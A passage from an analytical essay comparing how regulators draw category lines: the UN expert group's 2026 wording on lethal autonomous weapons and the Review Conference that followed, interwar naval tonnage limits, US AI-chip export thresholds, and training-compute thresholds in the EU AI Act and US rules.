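| Targets set in advance (A) | A system stays in the category if an operator sets target parameters | The same, except where personnel have determined a specific group of targets |
| Uses that kill nobody (B) | Do not exclude a system | Do not exclude a system that is capable of killing |
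| Status (C) | Open to later change, including exclusions | Without prejudice to future understandings |

Both versions require a system to identify, select and engage a target, where the group's 2019 wording had "or".

The final text also lacks the words "in the execution of these tasks". Someone could now argue that a person who only steers a drone is intervening, even if the drone chooses its own target. The delegates probably did not intend this. Nigeria, for one, praised the paragraph because it focused on the capacity to identify, select and engage targets without intervention.

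### "Lethal"

The word "lethal" was in the group's mandate, but many delegations did not want it to limit the category. Panama argued on 31 August that the term has no basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. The December text kept "lethal" in the name but added sub-paragraph B, so that a system remained in the category even if used only to injure people or damage objects.

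South Korea was ready to accept the paragraph but, to meet other delegations' concerns, suggested adding "with lethal force" or similar words to the main sentence while leaving sub-paragraph B unchanged. Ireland objected that this would upset a compromise that had taken years to reach. New Zealand worried that the addition could make the category too narrow or contradict sub-paragraph B. It thought that if the group wanted the addition anyway, the group should state that "lethal" referred to what the system could do, whether or not a particular use killed anyone.

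The result was close to New Zealand's condition. The main sentence now refers to loss of life. But according to the United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting, the Chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. A drone that destroys an empty truck is therefore in the category if it could have attacked an occupied one. An automatic gun that could fire only at missiles would be harder to include, while one that could also shoot down a crewed aircraft would qualify.

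### "Functionally integrated"

The phrase "functionally integrated" indicated which equipment counted as part of the weapon. As Sari reads it, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it.

Some delegations disliked the phrase. South Korea saw an American proposal to replace it as an attempt to clarify the same idea, while Germany and Colombia were willing to consider other wordings. New Zealand's main concern was that the components should operate together to identify, select and engage targets. The final text uses "operating together". The Chair assured delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old but avoided a term they might understand differently.

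Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers normally design a launcher for its missile, but modern forces also connect sensors, analytical software and weapons in looser networks. These networks may use a different combination of sensor, software and weapon for each attack, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Sari adds that governments might have to extend the legal reviews required for new weapons to equipment that is not itself a weapon, because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

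This consequence depends on a literal reading, and a government could reply that "capable" describes the combination rather than each sensor in it. Even so, the new wording makes the status of targeting software less certain. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier rolling text would not cover AI systems that only inform a person's targeting decisions. A network that needs a person's approval for each strike is still outside the category, but if its operators can switch off the approval step, it is arguably capable of attacking without them.

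### Capability, design and purpose

Several governments wanted the characterization to depend on what a system was designed to do or on its primary function. Ireland opposed this on 31 August because it saw another loophole. A manufacturer could describe a drone as designed for use under an operator's control even if its software could choose targets on its own.

Before the report's adoption, the Chair recorded that the group had considered such proposals but had not adopted them. Under the Geneva wording, neither the designers' purpose nor a system's primary function determines whether it belongs in the category, so a drone that could choose its own targets would normally count as autonomous even if an army always had an operator choose them. The American directive leaves this question open by using both "can" and "intended".

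A capability test is harder to evade by relabeling a weapon, but it is hard for outsiders to apply. The ability may exist only in software, so an army could add or remove it with an update that doesn't visibly change the drone.

### "A specific group of targets"

The fiercest dispute over paragraph 25 on 31 August was about the second sentence of sub-paragraph A, which was not in the December text. The first sentence keeps a weapon in the category when people give it only the characteristics of possible targets. The second excludes a system when people have themselves determined a specific group of targets. Germany connected this exclusion with fire-and-forget missiles, which usually pursue a target that an operator has chosen. The wording also resembles the phrase "specific target groups" in the American directive.

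Ireland, Brazil, Pakistan and others thought the second sentence would exclude problematic weapons from the category. Ireland said that an operator's original assessment of the targets becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed adding words that Panama described as referring to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Ireland, Nigeria, New Zealand and others welcomed the proposal.

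Delegates also disagreed about where to put the word "specific". The Chair had suggested "specific group of targets", but the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh said the Chair's wording could let a system pick individual targets within a broad category, while the alternative made clear that a human had determined each one. South Korea and Spain thought a second "specific" would add little or nothing.

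The Chair kept his word order and recorded an interpretation. The phrase means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if people specify only a class of targets and the system decides which of them to attack. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank in a valley would therefore be using an autonomous weapon.

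This meets most of Bangladesh's concern but less of Ireland's, because the Chair's explanation sets no limit on how much time may pass between the human decision and the attack. Drones hunting for the scattered tanks in Just Security's example would still seem to be attacking the group that people chose.

The sentence also fits awkwardly with the capability test. A drone's capability is the same on every flight, but whether people have determined the group of targets depends on the mission. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the same drone as an autonomous weapon on one mission but not on the next. The Chair asked states to read the two parts of sub-paragraph A together, which helps with the difference between a group and a class but does not solve this problem.

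### What the report left out and how states read it

The Chair stated his interpretations at a formal meeting, but the main sentence of paragraph 25 does not include them. Similarly, the Washington delegates of 1922 agreed on the scope of their piracy clause in discussion but did not explain it in the treaty. If the parties write paragraph 25 into a treaty, a government that dislikes an interpretation could ask why the text does not contain it.

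As the group settled the category, it also dropped some of the duties attached to it. The December text would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair deleted that paragraph on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block agreement. Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum basis for further work.

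Portugal argued that delegates could be more flexible because they were not writing law, and France reminded them that the text was not a treaty. Türkiye's delegate said that her country could join the consensus only on the understanding that the report created no new obligations. In her view, "must" in the report referred to duties that each state already had. She added that states outside Additional Protocol I, including Türkiye, did not take on that treaty's duties by accepting the report. She also did not read the report's references to human judgment and control as requiring constant direct human control. Türkiye regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

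Accounts of the result also differed. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but gave states enough to start negotiating.

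### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on the group's future work. At a preparatory meeting in September, covered in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia welcomed the report and hoped the conference would endorse it. Russia also said its position on regulation was unchanged. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Austria answered that another mandate limited to discussion would resolve none of the remaining disagreements.

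In October, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference committee on autonomous weapons, proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also describes a plan by seven countries to finish a year earlier, after twenty-five days of negotiations. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

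The conference opened on 16 November with Russia objecting to the agenda. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) recounts from Politico and NPR reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued the talks informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria were among the states that wanted binding rules.

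*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the draft briefly referred to a "framework protocol", a term apparently nobody could explain. Supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

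At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of binding rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. The parties announced the deal an hour later. They will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any party can still block a protocol.

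### Delay or groundwork

On the final night, governments argued about what they might have to do about autonomous weapons, and Løvold's account mentions no dispute over what such a weapon is. This supports the view that some governments had used the long search for wording to delay a treaty. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* had already accused a small group of highly militarised states of using consensus to weaken reports and prevent negotiations. If Russia's main objection had been the missing description, its position should have shifted at least a little after September.

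Delay is a less convincing explanation of the whole process. The disputes over paragraph 25 were about real differences between weapons, and the Chair's explanations settled some of these disputes. The number of governments willing to negotiate also rose from 42 to over 70 as the text developed, though this does not show that the wording persuaded them. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to go outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated there could start from the description in paragraph 25, although the states that joined the consensus could answer that they had accepted it only without prejudice to later talks.

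Agreement on a non-binding description is weak evidence that the same governments would accept the category in a treaty. A shared description was not enough to start negotiations. It is unclear whether one was necessary, because Russia opposed a treaty both before and after the group agreed on a description. Even governments impatient to begin negotiating treated the wording as important. Ireland thought it was futile to aim for a watertight text, yet it fought over one sentence in sub-paragraph A, presumably because it expected that sentence to reappear in a treaty.

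## Numerical limits: warship tonnage and AI chip performance

On 6 February 1922, the five naval powers signed both the treaty that left "merchant ship" undefined and another that classified warships by weight and gun size. The copy held by the National Library of New Zealand defines a new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches. Except for carriers, a ship's classification did not depend on its purpose or its captain's conduct. Since 2022 the United States has used numbers in much the same way to decide which AI chips need a licence for export to China. Shipbuilders and chip companies could see the limits before starting a new design, and they designed their products to stay within them.

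### What counted as a ton

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. It can fall by thousands of tons during a voyage as the ship burns fuel, so the delegates had to agree on what load to count towards the limit. Their "standard displacement" counted a ship ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. This suited navies that had to cross oceans, because they needed the most fuel. It also let designers extend a ship's range while adding only the weight of the extra tanks to its standard displacement.

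A later naval treaty, signed in 1936, defined tonnage separately for submarines. According to the National Library of New Zealand's copy, the definition excluded the weight of fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water, ballast water and any water in the non-watertight parts of the hull. A submarine on patrol could therefore weigh far more than its official tonnage without breaking any rule.

Each government reported the displacement of its own ships, and the treaties provided no inspectors. A foreign naval attaché could count a cruiser's guns from the quay but could not weigh the ship. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an article on a naval history website, describes extensive cheating by Japan, Italy and Germany, including a "10,000 ton" ship that weighed about 12,000 tons. Everyone agreed that such a ship broke the limit, but only the builder knew its weight.

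### Treaty cruisers

The 1922 treaty capped every warship other than a capital ship or aircraft carrier at 10,000 tons, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that the delegates argued so heatedly about limiting the total tonnage of smaller ships that they gave up on the idea. They took the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns from Britain's Hawkins class, and navies soon adopted the maximum as the standard size for a cruiser.

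Navies predictably built cruisers to the maximum tonnage, because a larger cruiser is usually stronger and the extra tonnage cost only money. For aircraft carriers, however, Japan had a total limit of 81,000 tons, so each extra ton in one ship left less for the others.

Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade but could not afford that many large ones, so at Geneva in 1927 it proposed a class of light cruisers limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The United States wanted a total of about 250,000 tons, less than half of what the British plan required, and the conference failed.

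Three years later, at London, the powers divided cruisers into light ones, with guns of 6.1 inches or less, and heavy ones, with larger guns. Britain could have 15 heavy cruisers, the United States 18 and Japan 12. The treaty limited each country's total tonnage of light cruisers, but each ship could still weigh 10,000 tons. The United States and Japan then built light cruisers close to that weight with 15 guns each. After leaving the treaty system, Japan replaced the guns on its Mogami class with 8-inch ones, which turned those ships into heavy cruisers.

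The 1936 treaty instead left a gap between cruisers and battleships. It lowered the cap on cruisers to 8,000 tons and, until 1943, forbade new battleships of less than 17,500 tons or with main guns under 10 inches, so the parties could build almost nothing in between. Without the battleship minimums, according to Naval Gazing, a government could have built a cruiser to the old treaty limit and called it a capital ship. A wide gap makes small errors less important, because a navy might pass off a 9,000-ton cruiser as an 8,000-ton one but could hardly pass it off as a battleship.

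### Ryujo and Surcouf

The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft. In 1929 Japan began building the *Ryujo*, which was planned at about 8,000 tons and whose only purpose was to carry aircraft. In Hart's terms, it belonged to the core of the ordinary meaning of "aircraft carrier". But it was too light to be a carrier under the treaty, so it would not have counted toward Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit.

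The London treaty of 1930 closed the loophole while the ship was still under construction. Its new definition, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covered any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The Japanese navy added a second hangar, which made the ship top-heavy, and later had to rebuild it. Japan ended up with a worse ship than it could have built openly, and the ship was not exempt from the limit.

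Without the number, the definition of a carrier depended entirely on what the designers intended. A cruiser with a landing deck remained a cruiser unless its designers had meant it exclusively as a carrier. The drafters of 1922 had limited carriers to ten 8-inch guns and normally to 27,000 tons, to stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier. But they let each navy convert two existing capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and the U.S. Navy's history suggests that they may not have foreseen how strongly this would encourage navies to convert hulls instead of scrapping them.

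Besides regulating how submarines could treat merchant ships, the 1930 treaty limited them to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns. Each navy could have three of up to 2,800 tons. France had already launched the *Surcouf*, which displaced 2,880 tons and carried 8-inch guns, so the treaty let France keep one submarine of that description. The exception covered only a submarine already launched, so no other government could design one to fit it.

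### Whether the tonnage limits worked

The clearest effect was on battleships. The 1922 treaty capped them at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and the parties agreed to stop building them for ten years. In 1930 they extended the pause by five years and scrapped or disarmed more old ships, leaving Britain and the United States with 15 each and Japan with 9.

Naval Gazing argues that the limits were valuable even when governments cheated, because a navy was better off facing a cruiser 2,000 tons over the limit than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. The article also says the British and American governments would not have paid for another arms race. If so, some of the restraint that seems to have come from the treaties came from those governments' unwillingness to spend.

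Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the system failed to halt naval rivalry and was vulnerable because it did not cover every region or every kind of technology. The limits held reasonably well for battleships, but in the 1920s competition moved to cruisers, whose total tonnage nobody had limited. The final break came over fleet size, not measurement, when Japan left the second London conference because Britain and the United States would not let it have an equal fleet.

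### A formula for chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It wanted to keep China from using them to develop weapons and surveillance systems, particularly by training AI models. The rule, as reproduced by Justia (2022), covered a chip only if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800.

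The score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS later named the result total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. A chip can often do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, in which case both give the same score. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. TPP measures a chip's speed, whereas the limits in frontier AI laws are based on the total number of operations used to train a model.

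In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data exchange and added performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area in square millimetres

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that analysed more than 100 chips under the new rule, explains why the rule includes this second measure. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 so that Chinese companies could not make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. But that limit alone would also have caught old data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. Density separates newer designs from older ones because newer manufacturing methods fit more computing into each square millimetre.

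According to CSET, the 2023 limits require a regular licence for a chip designed or marketed for data centres if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For China, an expedited licence is enough for weaker data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Gaming chips need a licence only if their TPP is at least 4,800, and then only an expedited one.

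### From the A100 to the H20

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, publishes the figures needed to apply both rules. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of 15,824. Nvidia made the A800 and later the H20 for the Chinese market.

| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
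|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0 | Licence required | Licence required |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0 | Not covered | Licence required |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | Licence required | Licence required |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | Would not have been covered | Not covered |

The A800 is an A100 with slower connections to other chips. Nvidia cut the data transfer rate by a third and kept the computing speed the same. That took the chip outside the 2022 rule, which covered only chips that met both its data transfer and computing conditions. Slower connections do hinder training when thousands of chips work on one model, because they must keep exchanging results. BIS nevertheless believed that chips like this could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".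 According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said the new limits were necessary to cover chips that fell below the 2022 thresholds but were still useful for training military AI.

For the H20, Nvidia had to give up much more. It kept the fast connections, which no longer counted, and reduced the TPP to 2,368, just below 2,400. In raw arithmetic, a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. The density limit also prevented Nvidia from making the chip small. At that TPP, any chip of 740 square millimetres or less would have reached a density of 3.2 and needed an expedited licence. Nvidia used the H100's large piece of silicon and disabled much of its computing power.

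The A800 and H20 both fall just below an export limit, but only the A800 is good evidence that the limit was badly drawn. It was nearly as useful as the restricted chips for the purpose BIS cared about, while the H20 was much worse for training. A government that limits exports rather than banning them expects companies to sell products below the limit, and BIS wrote in its 2023 rule that the original controls were also meant not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. The useful test of a limit is therefore what a designer had to sacrifice to get under it.

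TPP and density also fail to measure memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic when a company runs a finished model for its users. The H20 could read its memory slightly faster than the H100. China had been buying the H20 lawfully for more than a year when, in April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, as would any other chip that matched its memory speed or connection speed.

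### Deciding how to measure a chip

A formula in the rule settles most arguments about whether a chip is advanced, but someone still has to choose the inputs. Nvidia advertises speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, that are double its ordinary "dense" speeds. The A100 would score 9,984 on the sparse figure. BIS chose dense figures, and the 2022 rule required exporters to use the highest one that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. This makes the number easy to check from documents. A company that wants to sell chips also has a reason not to understate their speed, whereas a navy had no such reason when reporting its tonnage.

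The definition of area also needed explaining. In November 2023, several weeks after BIS issued the rule, a Commerce Department official clarified at a briefing that companies should count the whole area of the logic chips, including the small memories built into them, but not separate stacks of memory in the same package. Including those stacks would have lowered the reported density. The rule also counts all the chips on one circuit board together, so that a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a powerful chip into several weak ones.

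CSET notes that factories making chips for other companies cannot calculate TPP from the design files their customers send, and mostly have to trust what the customers tell them. BIS requires these factories to investigate any design that has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. This simpler test is a proxy for TPP, which is itself a proxy for a chip's usefulness in training AI.

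Companies complained that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a few specialists could understand it. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed, but said it had rewritten the chip entry partly to make the calculations simpler. The calculation is simpler, but the 2023 rule has more limits to compare the result with, and it also considers whether a company "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. Like the naval treaties' definition of an aircraft carrier, the chip rule depends partly on the designer's purpose. Performance figures alone would have caught gaming chips that BIS did not want to control.

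### The rules in force in December 2026

The October 2023 classifications still apply. Holland & Knight (2026) list both groups of chips as requiring a licence for companies headquartered in China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the requirement includes those companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export some chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the Nvidia H200 as an example, and lists conditions such as independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply. Chips that enter the United States for testing would presumably face a 25 percent tariff, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce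 Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 limit. Exporters still need permission to sell chips above that limit, but exceeding it is no longer a strong indication of whether BIS will approve the sale.

Limits on single chips have the same weakness as the 1922 limit on single cruisers, since they do not restrict the total. The Biden administration tried to limit the total in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes one provision, which allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single customer, or about 1,700 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

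A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced a different total. It concerns companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (roughly 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s) to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days to obtain a licence.

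The dispute will probably now be about what counts as one data centre. The rule adds together "linked" sites, meaning those that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two sites that each provide 7,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers are both under the limit if counted separately, but exceed it by 2,000,000 if they are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve these customers from the rest. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

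### Whether the chip limits achieved their aim

CSET expected the 2023 limits to make Chinese companies rely on stockpiles and weaker chips, and to put cloud providers such as Alibaba and Tencent at a disadvantage against American ones. On this view, the limits work by raising costs. A company that needs seven chips to do the work of one also needs more electricity, space and connections between chips, even if it eventually trains the same model.

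Critics argued early on that the controls would hurt American companies without depriving China of chips. A member of Congress forwarded to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. CSET also thought the limits would increase the pressure on Chinese companies to develop their own chips. If those companies succeed, the controls will have delayed China but also made it a stronger competitor.

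Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad supports both arguments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Chinese companies would have had less reason to rent abroad if they could easily have obtained equivalent chips at home, so the limits seem to have hindered them. But CSET had pointed out in 2023 that they could rent, and the government took three years to restrict the practice.

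Neither side can easily show whether the controls have slowed China's military use of AI, which was their stated aim. CSET called this an open question in 2023, and many steps separate a chip with a given TPP from a finished weapon. The aim has also become less clear. If the United States can safely sell some H200s to China, then a TPP of 4,800 does not mark the point at which a chip becomes dangerous. A defender of the policy could reply that Nvidia now makes much faster chips, so China would still be behind with H200s. That argument supports a limit that rises with the performance of the best American chips, but the limit has stayed at 4,800 since 2022.

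## Training compute: the number that defines a frontier model

Laws on frontier AI identify the models they cover mainly by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. American rules have mostly set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers can calculate the figure before training starts, just as shipbuilders can calculate a ship's tonnage before construction. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to correspond to a more capable model.

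### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, with one multiplication and one addition each. That makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, which gives a simple formula:

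Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. Llama 3.1's training compute is therefore almost four times the European threshold but just over a third of the American one.

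A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second and finish training Llama 3.1 in roughly 70 days. The same chips would take about six months to perform 10^26 operations.

For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters, because the inactive ones add no operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. A statute is unlikely to specify which parameters to count, even though this can determine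 whether a model exceeds the threshold.

### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a specialised model trained with far less compute might help someone design a pathogen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate requirement that applied to cloud providers with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

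No known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations when President Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold. The threshold was therefore a guess about how much compute the next generation of models would use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above the threshold.

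The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule used it to identify "controlled models". California and New York then put it into their frontier AI laws, alongside revenue thresholds for developers, and so relied on a 2023 judgment about models that did not yet exist. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

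### Europe's line at 10^25

The EU defines its systemic-risk category by a model's capabilities, and training compute only creates a presumption about them. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

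Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The category therefore changes as the best models improve. When GPT-4 was the most advanced model, 10^25 was a reasonable sign that a competitor was close behind it. Mistral Large, a French model from early 2024 that Epoch AI puts at 1.1 × 10^25, is still above the line, though it is far behind the most advanced models of 2026. Many older models are likewise still presumed to have these capabilities but no longer meet the definition.

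Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the test, or after it becomes known that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* adds that developers have to allocate compute in advance, so they can often know before training ends that a model will meet it. The developer may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category, so the burden of proof is on the developer, who knows most about the model.

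The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters, the data and the compute. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, which generates proteins and took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a tenth of the European threshold but was ten times Biden's separate threshold for biological models.

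First, however, a model must count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a second compute threshold for this. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is typical of the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula above, that would mean nearly 17 trillion tokens. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after a public consultation because the models below that level among its original examples came from academic and non-profit researchers.

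The guidelines exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even at 10^24 FLOP, but can include one below 10^23 FLOP if it performs an unusually wide range of tasks. ESM3 fails the language test because it generates proteins, so a case for designating it has to rely on the exception for range of tasks. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and calls the criterion "indicative". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

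Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, as the law firm Slaughter and May summarises them, a company normally becomes responsible as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. A company that knows Llama's training compute can therefore do almost four times as much further training before becoming a provider as one that cannot find out or estimate it. DeepSeek probably used much less than a third of V3's training compute to turn it into the reasoning model R1, which was far better at mathematics and programming.

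### The line after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament adopted a set of amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says the changes are mostly cosmetic and mainly buy time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Commission's text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 marks no amendment, so the compute threshold remains 10^25. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

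The Commission can change the figure without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, but notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment. The Act also doesn't specify whether better algorithms are a reason to raise or lower the threshold.

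### The argument for using compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute as a regulatory measure. Its argument depends on four claims. More compute generally produces more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can measure compute before releasing a model, and even before training it. They cannot easily stay below a compute threshold without giving up capability. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small developers.

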